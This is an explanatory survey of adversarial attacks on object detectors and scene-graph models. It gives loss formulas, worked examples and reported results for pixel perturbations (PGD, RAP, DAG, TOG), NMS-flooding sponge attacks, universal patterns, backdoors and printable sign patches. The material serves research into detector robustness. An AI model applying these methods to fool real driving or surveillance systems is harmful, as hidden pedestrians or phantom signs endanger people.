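# Adversarial vulnerability of object detectors and scene-graph models

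## What object detectors and scene-graph models produce, and what it means to attack them

An object detector is a machine-learning model that locates the objects in an image and labels each one, for example as a car or a pedestrian. A scene-graph model adds the relations between objects, such as "person on bicycle". A 3D scene graph ties objects and relations to a map of a street or a building so that a robot can plan with them. All of these models make mistakes on ordinary images, and an attacker can cause others by changing pixels, sticking a printed pattern on a sign, or adding doctored pictures to the training data.

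Much of the theory of such attacks comes from image classification, a simpler task in which the model returns one label for the whole image. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the model give a wrong output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the main method for finding such inputs to 2013, when two research groups independently used a model's gradients to compute them.

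The usual statement of the problem comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Let x be the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Training lowers L by adjusting θ. The attacker leaves θ alone and looks for a change δ to the image:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ inside an allowed set S

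The set S limits the attacker. Most often it says that no pixel value may move by more than some amount ε, typically 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The gradient of L with respect to the image gives, for every pixel, the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α, and after each one an operation Π pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back to the limit:

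x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Suppose a pixel starts at 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2, and brightening it always raises the loss. It goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would give 130, but the projection returns it to 128. The attack changes every pixel this way at once, and together these small changes can flip the label.

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, and PGD became a standard attack for measuring robustness. But their evidence came from classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, which are simpler than street scenes.

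### What the models return

Given a photograph of a pedestrian crossing in front of a parked car at a junction, with a stop sign at the kerb, a classifier might return "street". A detector has to identify each object and locate it. *A Brief History of Visual Object Detection* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this as recognition plus localization. The detector's output is a list of labels with confidence scores, perhaps "car, 0.97", "pedestrian, 0.94" and "stop sign, 0.88", and the coordinates of a box for each entry.

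*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a detector narrows many candidate boxes to a short final list. Each candidate has an "objectness" score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a score for every class. The detector first discards candidates with low confidence. Then non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the best-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it strongly. An attacker can target any of these numbers, and most patch attacks lower the scores.

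A scene graph turns the list into a network. Its nodes are objects and its edges are relations, written as subject-predicate-object triplets: "pedestrian – in front of – car". Chang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Scene Graphs*, note that n objects allow at most n × n edges, from which the model drops the irrelevant ones. In the common two-stage design, the probability of the whole graph SG for an image I is a product:

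P(SG | I) = P(B | I) · P(O | B, I) · P(R | B, O, I)

Here B stands for the boxes, O for the object labels and R for the relations. The relations depend on the boxes and labels, so an attacker who corrupts a box may also cause a false relation without further effort. Models also produce false relations when no one is attacking them. Chang and colleagues give the example of a model that turns "dog sitting inside car" into "dog driving car". Any study of attacks on relations must account for how often such errors occur without an attack.

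A 3D scene graph adds position and persistence. *3D Scene Graph* (Armeni, He and colleagues, 2019) describes a graph with four layers (building, rooms, objects and cameras), all attached to a 3D model of the building. *3D Scene Graphs* (Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general definition, in which each node corresponds to the set of map points that the object or region occupies. Outdoors, the layers may be roads and intersections, then lanes, then objects. The stop sign at the junction would have a place in the map and a parent node for the intersection, and it would stay in the graph after the camera had turned away. A falsely detected stop sign might be recorded and kept in the same way.

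Each kind of output brings its own errors:

| Error | Change in the output | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object (hiding attack) | A box disappears | No pedestrian in the list |
| Invented object (appearing attack) | A box appears where there is nothing | A second pedestrian on empty road |
| Mislabelled object | The box stays, the label changes | The stop sign becomes a speed-limit sign |
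| Misplaced object | The label stays, the box or map position moves | The pedestrian's box slides on to the pavement |
| False relation | The triplet changes | "Pedestrian behind car" |

Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, define the hiding, appearing and mislabelling attacks by comparing the detector's output before and after the attack. Misplacement gets less attention, but *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) targets the boxes. One error can also cause another. If the pedestrian's box moves far enough, the relation "in front of" becomes false even though both labels are still right.

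### Why figures for classifiers do not carry over

A classifier's robustness figure is the share of altered images that it still labels correctly. There is no simple way to convert that into a figure for a detector. To hide a pedestrian, an attacker must suppress every candidate box that would otherwise survive on that spot, and the attack fails if even one remains. NIST calls evading a detector harder than evading a classifier because the attack has to work in many boxes of different sizes. But a detector can also fail in more ways. For example, an attacker can add phantom cars without hiding anything.

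*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 61 object detectors under attack and under ordinary image damage such as blur and fog. Detectors that did better on clean images also coped better with damage, but overall the benchmark found no correlation between clean accuracy and resistance to attack. Mądry and colleagues had found that larger capacity mattered a good deal for the robustness of classifiers. Among detectors, size helped only moderately, far less than that research would suggest, and the choice of architecture seemed to matter more.

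These results probably overstate the detectors' robustness. The benchmark used PGD and a closely related method, both general-purpose, so that every architecture faced the same test. This is fair for ranking models, but less informative about how well a detector would withstand an attack designed for its own boxes and scores. The paper acknowledges that its choice of attacks may miss such weaknesses.

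### Measuring success

Every measure for detectors needs a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. The customary threshold is 0.5. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, an area of 4,000. Under attack, the detector returns a box over only the upper body, 40 wide and 45 high. This box lies wholly inside the true one, so the overlap is 1,800, the total area is 4,000, and IoU = 1,800 / 4,000 = 0.45. The pedestrian therefore counts as missed, even though the predicted box covers part of the pedestrian and has the right label.

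Mean average precision (mAP) is calculated from these matches. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If there are ten pedestrians and ten boxes, eight of them correct, both values are 0.8. Lowering the confidence threshold lets in more boxes, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes. mAP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, while mAP50–95 averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

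mAP works well enough as a measure of accuracy, but as a measure of an attack it mixes false boxes with missed objects, which should be counted separately. If an attack adds six false boxes to the ten in the example, precision falls to 8/16, or 0.5, while recall stays at 0.8. If the false boxes have high scores, mAP drops too, even though the attack hid no pedestrians. *BadDet+* (2026), a study of detectors with planted backdoors, reports results for UBA, an earlier attack meant to make objects disappear. UBA lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN detector to 3.75, which on its own would suggest near-total success, but only 44.35% of the targeted objects disappeared. Against DINO, a newer detector, the same attack gave an mAP of 0.19 and a disappearance rate of 97.88%.

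Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal, so its meaning depends on that goal. For classifiers, according to the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), it is the share of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies. For detectors, Cao and colleagues give the common formula as 1 − TP/TP′, where TP′ is the number of real objects and TP is the number that the detector still matches. Other papers use the name for different measures. The "success rate" of 80.44% against Faster R-CNN in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* equals the relative fall in mAP, from 27.20 to 5.32, and does not mean that the detector misplaced four in five objects.

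Even the common formula has the problem of the half-covered pedestrian, since it counts an attack as successful when the predicted box still has an IoU of 0.45. Cao and colleagues argue that a car would still brake for such a box, and they propose a stricter count, in which a person is hidden only if no predicted box touches them. By that standard, their own attack succeeded in at most 52% of images against detectors it was not computed on. This figure is higher than a count per person would be, because an image with ten pedestrians is a success if one of them vanishes. Crowds lower the figure, because a hidden person counts as detected if a neighbour's box clips them.

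It seems better to report missed objects and false alarms separately. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which studies detectors for radar images, gives the share of real objects missed (0.413 under its attack) and the number of false alarms per image (1.021) alongside mAP, so a reader can see that the patch causes both kinds of error.

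### What the attacker knows and can change

A success rate also means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can alter. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and gradients and can run PGD directly. Few real attackers would have this access, but the main reason to study white-box attacks, according to NIST, is that they test a system against the worst-case adversary.

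In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's parameters or gradients. The attacker can send the model many slightly different images and watch how its scores or labels change. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries against classifiers. The attacker can also try a transfer attack, which means computing the attack on a model they do have and hoping it also works on the target. Cao and colleagues allow their attacker a single substitute detector and a set of low-resolution photographs, then test the resulting patch on other detectors and on high-resolution driving images. In "gray-box" cases, which fall between white-box and black-box, the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters.

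An attacker can target these models in three main ways. The first is to edit the image's pixels after the camera has taken it, which requires some access to the file or video stream. The second is to change the physical scene, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign. The pattern then has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, and despite the limits of the camera. The third is to add or alter training examples before the model is trained. A backdoor planted this way usually requires the attacker to place a trigger in some of the training images and again in the scene.

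People who attack systems for gain may not use gradients. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing websites, in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. Web pages differ from street scenes, but real attackers of object detectors may also use cruder methods than the optimisation researchers use.

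### How widely these models are used

Papers on attacks tend to open with the claim that the models they target are widely used. How true this is depends on the model and on what counts as use.

Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector from 2015 that first proposes regions and then classifies them, is clearly widely used in research. NeurIPS (2025), the machine-learning conference, gave the paper its Test of Time award and counted more than 56,700 citations. Chang and colleagues describe a pre-trained Faster R-CNN as the usual first stage of a scene-graph model, and Armeni and colleagues built their 3D graphs from the detections of its descendant Mask R-CNN, which also traces each object's outline. Faster R-CNN also remains a baseline, and *BadDet+* tested attacks on it in January 2026.

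However, citations do not show which detectors run in cars or security cameras. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren et al., 2015) reported 5 frames per second on a graphics processor, which was fast at the time but is slow for a moving vehicle. The history by Ren and colleagues goes on to cover one-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD, and then detectors based on transformers. *Faster R-CNN vs YOLO26*, an undated page from Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools, discusses current practice. It recommends the older model for offline or server work where accuracy matters more than delay, and describes YOLO26, released in October 2025, as a real-time detector that does not use NMS. This advice is consistent with newer detectors being common in products, but the page gives no count of products, and the evidence for how common they are is thin. A result against Faster R-CNN is therefore directly relevant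 to a great deal of research software, but to a given product only if somebody shows that the attack transfers.

3D scene graphs are at an earlier stage. Rotondi and colleagues list more than 150 papers in a field whose first milestones date from 2019. The main uses include robot navigation, planning and object manipulation. Most work on planning and navigation has been done in simulation, with few tests on real robots. They attribute this partly to the robots' limited capabilities and partly to methods that assume a static or fully visible scene.

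## How Faster R-CNN finds objects and how altered pixels mislead each stage

*A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still describes Faster R-CNN as a leading choice for high-accuracy work such as autonomous driving and video surveillance. Faster R-CNN is also useful for understanding attacks, because an attacker can separately target the numbers that each stage produces.

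A backbone network turns the pixels into a coarse map of features. A region proposal network (RPN) scores about 20,000 candidate boxes on that map and passes on the best 300. The second stage gives each of these a label and a more exact box, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes the duplicates. Most of the attacks described here are white-box attacks that alter the image file. The main ones date from 2017 to 2022, so their figures come from detectors that have since had many successors.

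### The backbone

Ren et al. first resize the image so that its shorter side is 600 pixels. A typical photograph then measures about 1,000 × 600. The image passes through the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers that slide small filters across it. The backbone usually comes from a network already trained to classify images. Its output has one cell for every 16 pixels in each direction, or about 60 × 40 cells. Each cell holds a few hundred numbers that describe what is around that spot.

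The RPN reads the cells in blocks of 3 × 3. Each block depends on an area of the image 171 pixels across with ZF, the smaller backbone that Ren et al. tested, and 228 pixels across with VGG-16, the larger one. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide fills only a small part of that area, so the score for the pedestrian's box depends partly on the pavement and the parked car. An attacker may be able to change that score without altering the pedestrian's own pixels.

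An attack on the backbone corrupts the features before either stage uses them. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared four attacks on Faster R-CNN, including UEA (Unified and Efficient Adversary), which partly targets these features. UEA trains a separate generator network to produce altered images whose features resemble a random map chosen beforehand. The generator needs only one pass per image, so attack and detection together took 0.17 seconds. UEA lowered mAP from 67.37 to 18.07 on PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 kinds of object, while the other three attacks lowered it to below 5.

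Chow and colleagues attribute the weaker result to image size. The generator produces 300 × 300 pixel images, and enlarging them to the detector's 600 × 600 input size damages the pattern. When the detector itself ran at 300 × 300, UEA lowered mAP to 3.86.

### Anchors and the region proposal network

At every cell the RPN starts from nine reference boxes, which Ren et al. call anchors. They come in three sizes (with areas of 128², 256² and 512² pixels) and three shapes (square, tall and wide). That makes 60 × 40 × 9 = 21,600 anchors for a typical image, which the paper rounds to "roughly 20000". For each anchor the RPN returns an objectness score and four offsets that say how to move and stretch the anchor to fit the object:

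t_x = (x − x_a) / w_a,  t_y = (y − y_a) / h_a,  t_w = log(w / w_a),  t_h = log(h / h_a)

Here x and y are the coordinates of the predicted box's centre, w and h are its width and height, and the subscript a marks the same values for the anchor. If an anchor is 90 pixels wide with its centre at x = 400, and the pedestrian's box is 99 pixels wide with its centre at x = 418, then t_x = 18/90 = 0.2 and t_w = log(1.1), or about 0.095.

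During training, an anchor counts as positive if its IoU with a real object exceeds 0.7, or if no other anchor fits that object better. It counts as negative if its IoU with every real object is below 0.3, and training ignores the anchors in between. The loss has two parts:

L = (1/N_cls) · Σ L_cls(p_i, p_i*) + λ · (1/N_reg) · Σ p_i* · L_reg(t_i, t_i*)

The first part penalises wrong scores. Here p_i is the predicted probability that anchor i holds an object, p_i* is the right answer (1 or 0), and L_cls is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The second part penalises wrong offsets, and the factor p_i* makes it zero for negative anchors. Ren et al. set N_cls to 256 (the number of anchors they sample per image), N_reg to about 2,400 and λ to 10, which gives the two parts roughly equal weight.

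An attacker can follow the gradient of this same loss. If an anchor on the pedestrian has p = 0.9, its score adds 0.11 to the sum in the first part of the loss, and that amount rises to 2.30 if altered pixels bring p down to 0.1.

After scoring, NMS deletes any proposal whose IoU with a better-scoring one exceeds 0.7. About 2,000 remain, and at test time Ren et al. send only the top 300 to the second stage. If none of these lies near the pedestrian, the second stage has no proposal there to label.

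Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, aimed their attack, RAP, at the RPN. It considers only proposals that overlap a real object (IoU above 0.1) and score above 0.4. For these it minimises the sum of two terms:

label loss = Σ log(s_j)

shape loss = Σ [(Δx_j − τ)² + (Δy_j − τ)² + (Δw_j − τ)² + (Δh_j − τ)²]

Lowering the label loss pushes the scores s_j towards zero, and lowering the shape loss pushes the four offsets towards τ, which Li and colleagues set to 100,000. An offset of 1 already moves a box by its anchor's full width, so the offsets never reach τ and the loss keeps pushing the boxes.

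On 3,000 images from COCO, a dataset with 80 kinds of object, RAP lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone from 59.2 to 5.1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Random noise lowered it only to 58.7. Deeper backbones were somewhat more robust. With the 152-layer ResNet, mAP fell from 64.8 to 17.3.

It is less clear which of the two loss terms contributed more to the attack's success. With τ at 100,000, the derivative of the shape loss with respect to an offset has a magnitude of about 200,000, while the derivative of the label loss with respect to a score is 1/s, at most 2.5 for these proposals. Li and colleagues add the two gradients and scale the sum to a fixed length. Unless the scores are vastly more sensitive to the pixels than the offsets are, the shape loss almost entirely determines the direction of each step. The attack may therefore work more by misplacing boxes than by suppressing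 scores, and mAP does not separate the two effects.

Ren et al. had tested the detector on PASCAL VOC without some of the RPN's outputs. In one test, ignoring the offsets lowered mAP from 56.8 to 52.1, and ignoring the scores lowered it to 51.4, so the second stage can cope fairly well with crude proposals. The main RAP tests used a different dataset and backbone, but the gap between the two sets of results is large enough to suggest that an attack does much more damage by making the RPN's outputs wrong than by making them uninformative.

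### The second stage and the problem of the surviving box

The second stage takes the part of the feature map under each proposal. Region pooling reduces this part to a fixed-size grid, so the same layers can process a distant sign and a nearby bus. These layers return a score for every class, including "background", and a second set of offsets. The detector then drops boxes with low scores and applies NMS within each class.

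Several proposals usually cover the same object. Suppose four boxes reach the end of the pipeline for the pedestrian whose true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. Box A is the true box shifted 2 pixels right, B is shifted 5 pixels left, C is shifted 10 pixels down, and D covers only the top 70 pixels. The detector requires a score of at least 0.5, and NMS deletes a box if its IoU with a higher-scoring box exceeds 0.5.

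| Box | IoU with the pedestrian | Score, no attack | Only A suppressed | A, B and C suppressed | All suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| **Reported** | | A | B | D | nothing |

Without an attack, NMS keeps A and deletes the other three. If the attacker suppresses only A, B has the highest score and takes its place. Even D, which misses the pedestrian's legs, would count as a correct detection at the usual IoU threshold. The pedestrian disappears only when all four scores are below 0.5. The overlap helps the attacker somewhat, because the boxes share most of their features and a change that lowers one score will often lower the others.

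Mislabelling is difficult for a similar reason. If the attack relabels A as "dog" but leaves B as "pedestrian", NMS keeps both, because it compares boxes only within a class. The detector then reports a dog and a pedestrian in the same place.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, dealt with this by attacking many proposals at once. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), picks a random wrong class for each real class in the image and then minimises

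L = Σ [ f_correct(n) − f_wrong(n) ]

where f is the score that the second stage gives proposal n before scaling to probabilities. If a proposal scores 6 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "dog", it contributes 5 to the sum. Once the classifier gets a proposal wrong, DAG leaves it out of the next step and concentrates on the rest. Each step changes a pixel value by at most 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the attack stops when no proposal still has its correct label or after 150 steps.

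But changing the pixels also changes the RPN's proposals, and the classifier may label the new ones correctly even though it fails on the old ones. Xie and colleagues addressed this by raising the RPN's NMS threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 while computing the attack, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000. With boxes this dense, almost any new proposal is only a few pixels away from one the attack already covered.

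On 4,952 PASCAL VOC test images, DAG lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone from 69.14 to 5.92, taking 41 steps on average. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbations, which kept the size of the changes the same but destroyed their arrangement, mAP was 68.68. The detector was therefore failing because of the perturbations' pattern, not their size. Most of the patterns had little effect on detectors with a different backbone.

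### Choosing the error

DAG and RAP both need proposals. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, used only the loss that trains the detector, which has terms for objectness, box position and class. Their attack uses projected gradient descent. The limits were about 8 out of 255 in total and 2 per step, for ten steps. To choose an error, the attacker chooses a target output and a direction. The results below are for two one-stage detectors on PASCAL VOC:

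| TOG attack | Target output | Change in the loss | mAP of YOLOv3 (83.43 without attack) | mAP of SSD512 (79.83 without attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | No objects | Lower | 0.31 | 9.90 |
| Fabrication | The detector's original output | Raise | 1.41 | 8.34 |
| Mislabelling, to the second most likely class | Original boxes, wrong labels | Lower | 4.58 | 2.22 |
| Mislabelling, to the least likely class | Original boxes, wrong labels | Lower | 1.73 | 0.77 |

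In their later comparison, Chow and colleagues used only the objectness term for the vanishing and fabrication attacks. With "no objects" as the target, lowering this term hides objects and raising it creates false ones, so the two attacks differ only in sign.

Since mAP does not separate missed objects from false boxes, the later comparison also defines a success rate for each attack goal. The vanishing rate is the share of originally detected objects that no box covers after the attack. The fabrication rate is the share of images in which the number of boxes increases. One extra box is enough for an image to count, so a high fabrication rate does not necessarily mean many false boxes per image.

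The same comparison tested all four attacks on a single Faster R-CNN, with TOG in a general form that aims for any error at all:

| Attack | Main target | mAP (67.37 without attack) | Largest change to a pixel value, out of 255 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | The whole training loss | 2.64 | 8 | 1.68 |
| DAG | Labels of the proposals | 3.56 | 6 | 7.99 |
| RAP | The RPN | 4.78 | 21 | 4.04 |
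| UEA | Backbone features and proposal labels | 18.07 | 87 | 0.17 |

Chow and colleagues call TOG the most powerful of the four attacks, but it leads DAG by less than one point of mAP, and it altered nearly all of the pixels while DAG altered about half. TOG's clearer advantages are that it is faster and also works on detectors without an RPN.

The attacks differ more in how well they survive resizing. Chow and colleagues computed perturbations at 600 × 600 pixels and then ran the detector at 500 × 500, where its mAP without an attack was 68.00. TOG lowered it to 15.07, DAG to 46.58 and RAP to 56.96. An attacker who edits an image before the detector resizes it therefore has to allow for the resizing, or much of the effect may be lost. The near-total failures in the table are for an attacker who controls the exact pixels that reach the network.

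### Flooding NMS

An attack can also slow a detector down. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues studied this on three versions of YOLO in *Phantom Sponges* (2022). They first tried an existing method that makes a network use more computation. It failed because YOLO produces the same number of candidate boxes for every image of a given size, so the network always does the same amount of work. But the number of candidates that pass the confidence threshold and reach NMS depends on the image.

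Each round of NMS compares the best remaining box with all the others. Suppose 100 candidates form five tight groups of 20, one for each real object. The first round makes 99 comparisons and removes a whole group. The next rounds make 79, 59, 39 and 19, or 295 in total. If none of the 100 boxes overlap, each round removes only one box, and the total is 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950. Shapira and colleagues describe the number of comparisons in this worst case as factorial, but by their own account each round leaves one box fewer, which gives n(n − 1)/2, a quadratic total. Quadratic growth is much slower than factorial growth, but ten times as many boxes still take about a hundred times as many comparisons.

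The perturbation is optimised to minimise a loss with three terms. One raises the confidence of weak candidates until they pass the threshold, another shrinks the boxes so that fewer of them overlap, and the last keeps the detections of real objects nearly unchanged so that the attack is less obvious. These aims conflict. When all the weight was on the number of candidates, 19,200 boxes reached non-maximum suppression (NMS), but the detector found only 18% of the original objects. Shifting some weight to preserving objects raised that share to 56%, while the attack still added 13,800 candidates. In that case the phantom boxes gathered at the sides of the image, where real objects are less common.

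In the configuration that the paper highlights, processing took 45% longer and the detector still found 77% of the original objects. In a separate test on video, the frame rate fell from about 40 to about 16 frames per second. A car moving at 50 km/h travels roughly 35 centimetres per frame at the higher rate and 87 at the lower. Shapira and colleagues argue that the attack could go unnoticed for longer because most real objects stay in the output. This seems doubtful for a system that acts on its detections, since the output also includes the phantom boxes that survive NMS.

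The experiments used YOLO, and the results may not carry over to Faster R-CNN. The second stage of Faster R-CNN receives at most 300 proposals, which limits how many boxes can reach the final NMS, although the earlier NMS inside the RPN handles far more. Attacks on speed have continued to draw attention. For example, *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) is, according to its subtitle, about training detectors for small devices to resist them.

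### One perturbation for many images

DAG, RAP and most versions of TOG compute a new perturbation for each image, which takes too long for live video. A universal perturbation is a single pattern δ that the attacker adds to every image. To find it, the attacker minimises the average of the attack loss over many training images:

minimise (1/N) · Σ L_attack(x_i + δ), with δ inside the allowed set S

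The pattern then has to work on images that were not used to compute it. *Phantom Sponges* computed its pattern from 1,500 images and tested it on 500 others.

TOG also has a universal version, which makes objects vanish. Chow and colleagues computed its pattern from 12,800 images. This took eight hours for one YOLOv3 model, but adding the finished pattern to an image took 0.00136 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for an attack tailored to that image. The universal attack was weaker than the tailored one. It lowered the larger YOLOv3 model's mAP from 83.43 to 14.16, compared with 0.31 under the tailored attack. It lowered SSD512's mAP only from 79.83 to 46.17.

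The figures for the universal version are white-box results under the usual definition, because computing the pattern requires the detector's gradients. Chow and colleagues call this version a black-box attack because the attacker needs no access to the detector when applying the pattern.

Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025) adapt the idea to video in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*. They add one pattern to every frame of a clip to remove the boxes that Mask R-CNN, a descendant of Faster R-CNN, would otherwise report. Separate perturbations for each frame tend to flicker, and attacks that favour changing few pixels leave visible patches on moving objects.

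To avoid both, Jacob and colleagues penalise the nuclear norm of the pattern. Any grid of pixel changes is a sum of simple layers, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row. The nuclear norm adds up the strengths of these layers, so penalising it favours patterns with few layers. The result is a regular texture, mostly in the background. Changes well outside a box can make it disappear, which fits with the wide area that each backbone feature covers.

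They tested the method on surveillance and other video, and reported that it was more effective than two earlier attacks that also produce structured patterns. One of their measures is the number of boxes detected under attack divided by the number detected without it. A value of 0 means the attack removed every box, and a value above 1 means it added boxes overall. Other values are harder to interpret, because a clip that lost five real boxes and gained five false ones would score the same as an untouched clip. "Universal" is also a narrower claim here than in the earlier work, because the method averages the loss over the frames of one clip. The attacker therefore needs footage of the scene as well as the model.

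### What changes in YOLO and transformer detectors

One-stage detectors such as YOLO have no RPN and no region pooling. YOLOv3 to v5 predict boxes, objectness and class scores directly from the feature map, at several scales. Chow and colleagues note that DAG, RAP and UEA cannot attack such models directly, because all three use the RPN. TOG can attack them directly, and its effect on YOLOv3 was as severe as on Faster R-CNN.

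YOLOv10, a later version, no longer has an objectness score, so *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) optimised patches against its class confidences instead. YOLOv10 computes these in two output branches, one that assigns several predictions to each object and one that assigns a single prediction, and the attack lowers the confidences in both. The single-prediction branch lets the model run without NMS, in which case attacks that work by flooding NMS no longer apply.

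DETR, the first widely used transformer detector, uses neither anchors nor NMS. It starts from a fixed set of learned vectors called queries. Each query gathers information from the whole image and returns either one labeled box or "no object". Training matches every real object to exactly one query, which discourages duplicate boxes.

| Component | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 to v5 | YOLOv10 | DETR | Attacks that depend on it |
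|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region proposal network | Yes | No | No | No | DAG, RAP, UEA |
| Separate objectness score | Yes | Yes | No | No | TOG vanishing and fabrication, in their later form |
| NMS | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No | *Phantom Sponges* |
| Class scores with gradients back to the pixels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mislabelling, and hiding through the class score |

DETR still has the weakness in the last row. To hide a pedestrian from it, an attacker has to push the responsible query towards "no object" and keep other queries from detecting the pedestrian instead. The four overlapping boxes posed the same problem, though DETR probably has fewer predictions that could replace a suppressed one. The absence of NMS does not protect against other kinds of attack either. The UBA backdoor hid objects more reliably in DINO, a DETR-type detector, than in Faster R-CNN.

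In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) attacked YOLOv11, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR (a fast transformer detector) without using the models' gradients. For each detection, they first looked for a minimal set of pixels that still produces it when the rest of the image is masked. In 62.45% of cases, at least some of these pixels lay outside the bounding box.

They then disturbed these pixels once, with blur, noise, a small shift or a change in value, without refining the result. Disturbing the pixels inside the box removed 7.8% of YOLOv11's detections, and disturbing those outside removed 3.3%. For RT-DETR, the figures were 0.10% and 0.07%. This difference is weak evidence that transformers resist attack, because an attacker who optimises the perturbation could remove many more detections than a single blur does. The test also used simple images, in which the detector had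 found exactly one object.

The full method, BlackCAtt, searches for smaller and more effective changes within the same sets of pixels. It can also guide an existing black-box attack. Square Attack, a standard method that tries random square-shaped changes, altered 98.7% of an image's pixel values on average. When Navaratnarajah and colleagues restricted it to the pixels BlackCAtt had identified, it altered 7.2% and succeeded about as often.

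## Printed patches and camouflage that work through a camera

An attacker who sticks a printed pattern on a stop sign cannot control the exact pixels that reach the detector. A sign that is 200 pixels wide in the image at 5 metres is about 25 pixels wide at 40 metres, so a stripe 8 pixels wide shrinks to a single pixel. From 60 degrees to one side, the sign appears half as wide. Shade and sunlight change its colours, and movement blurs its edges. Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and a branch or the edge of the frame may hide part of the pattern. Much smaller changes can ruin a digital attack, as Chow and colleagues found when they resized images altered by RAP.

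### Optimising for many views at once

The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the pattern for the average of many simulated views instead of a single image. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, adapted it from image classifiers to Faster R-CNN. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for the pattern p that solves

minimise E[ L(M_t(x, p), y′) ] + c · ‖p − p₀‖²

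Here x is a background photograph and t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of size. M_t(x, p) is the image made by transforming the pattern p and pasting it onto the background. The loss L is low when the model returns y′, the label the attacker wants. E is the average over backgrounds and transformations, which the attacker estimates from random samples. The last term penalises differences from the normal sign p₀. A smaller c gives a more conspicuous pattern that also works better in real conditions.

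Suppose, ignoring the last term, that one candidate pattern has a loss of 0.1 at 5 metres and 3.1 at 20 metres, and a second has losses of 0.8 and 1.0. An attacker who optimised only for 5 metres would choose the first. EOT averages the loss over both distances, which gives 1.6 for the first pattern and 0.9 for the second, so an attacker using it would choose the second.

The loss against Faster R-CNN is also an average over the region proposals. The step that prunes the proposals has no usable gradient, so Chen and colleagues ran the region proposal network at each iteration, treated the surviving proposals as fixed, and computed the gradient through the second stage only.

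Many attacks add two more terms to the loss. Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RenderBender*, a survey of attacks that use 3D rendering, give formulas for both. The smoothness term, total variation, compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below:

TV(p) = Σ √[ (p(i, j+1) − p(i, j))² + (p(i+1, j) − p(i, j))² ]

If a pixel differs from one neighbour by 3 and from the other by 4, it adds 5 to the sum. Penalising this sum removes fine speckle, which a camera would blur away at a distance.

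The non-printability score multiplies the differences between a pixel's colour p̂ and every colour q that the printer can produce:

NPS(p̂) = Π |p̂ − q|

A pixel's score is the product of its distances from each printable colour, so it is zero if the pixel matches any of them. For a printer with only two greys, 0.2 and 0.7, a pixel of 0.25 scores 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225, while a white pixel of 1.0 scores 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The attacker minimises the sum of all pixel scores along with the rest of the loss.

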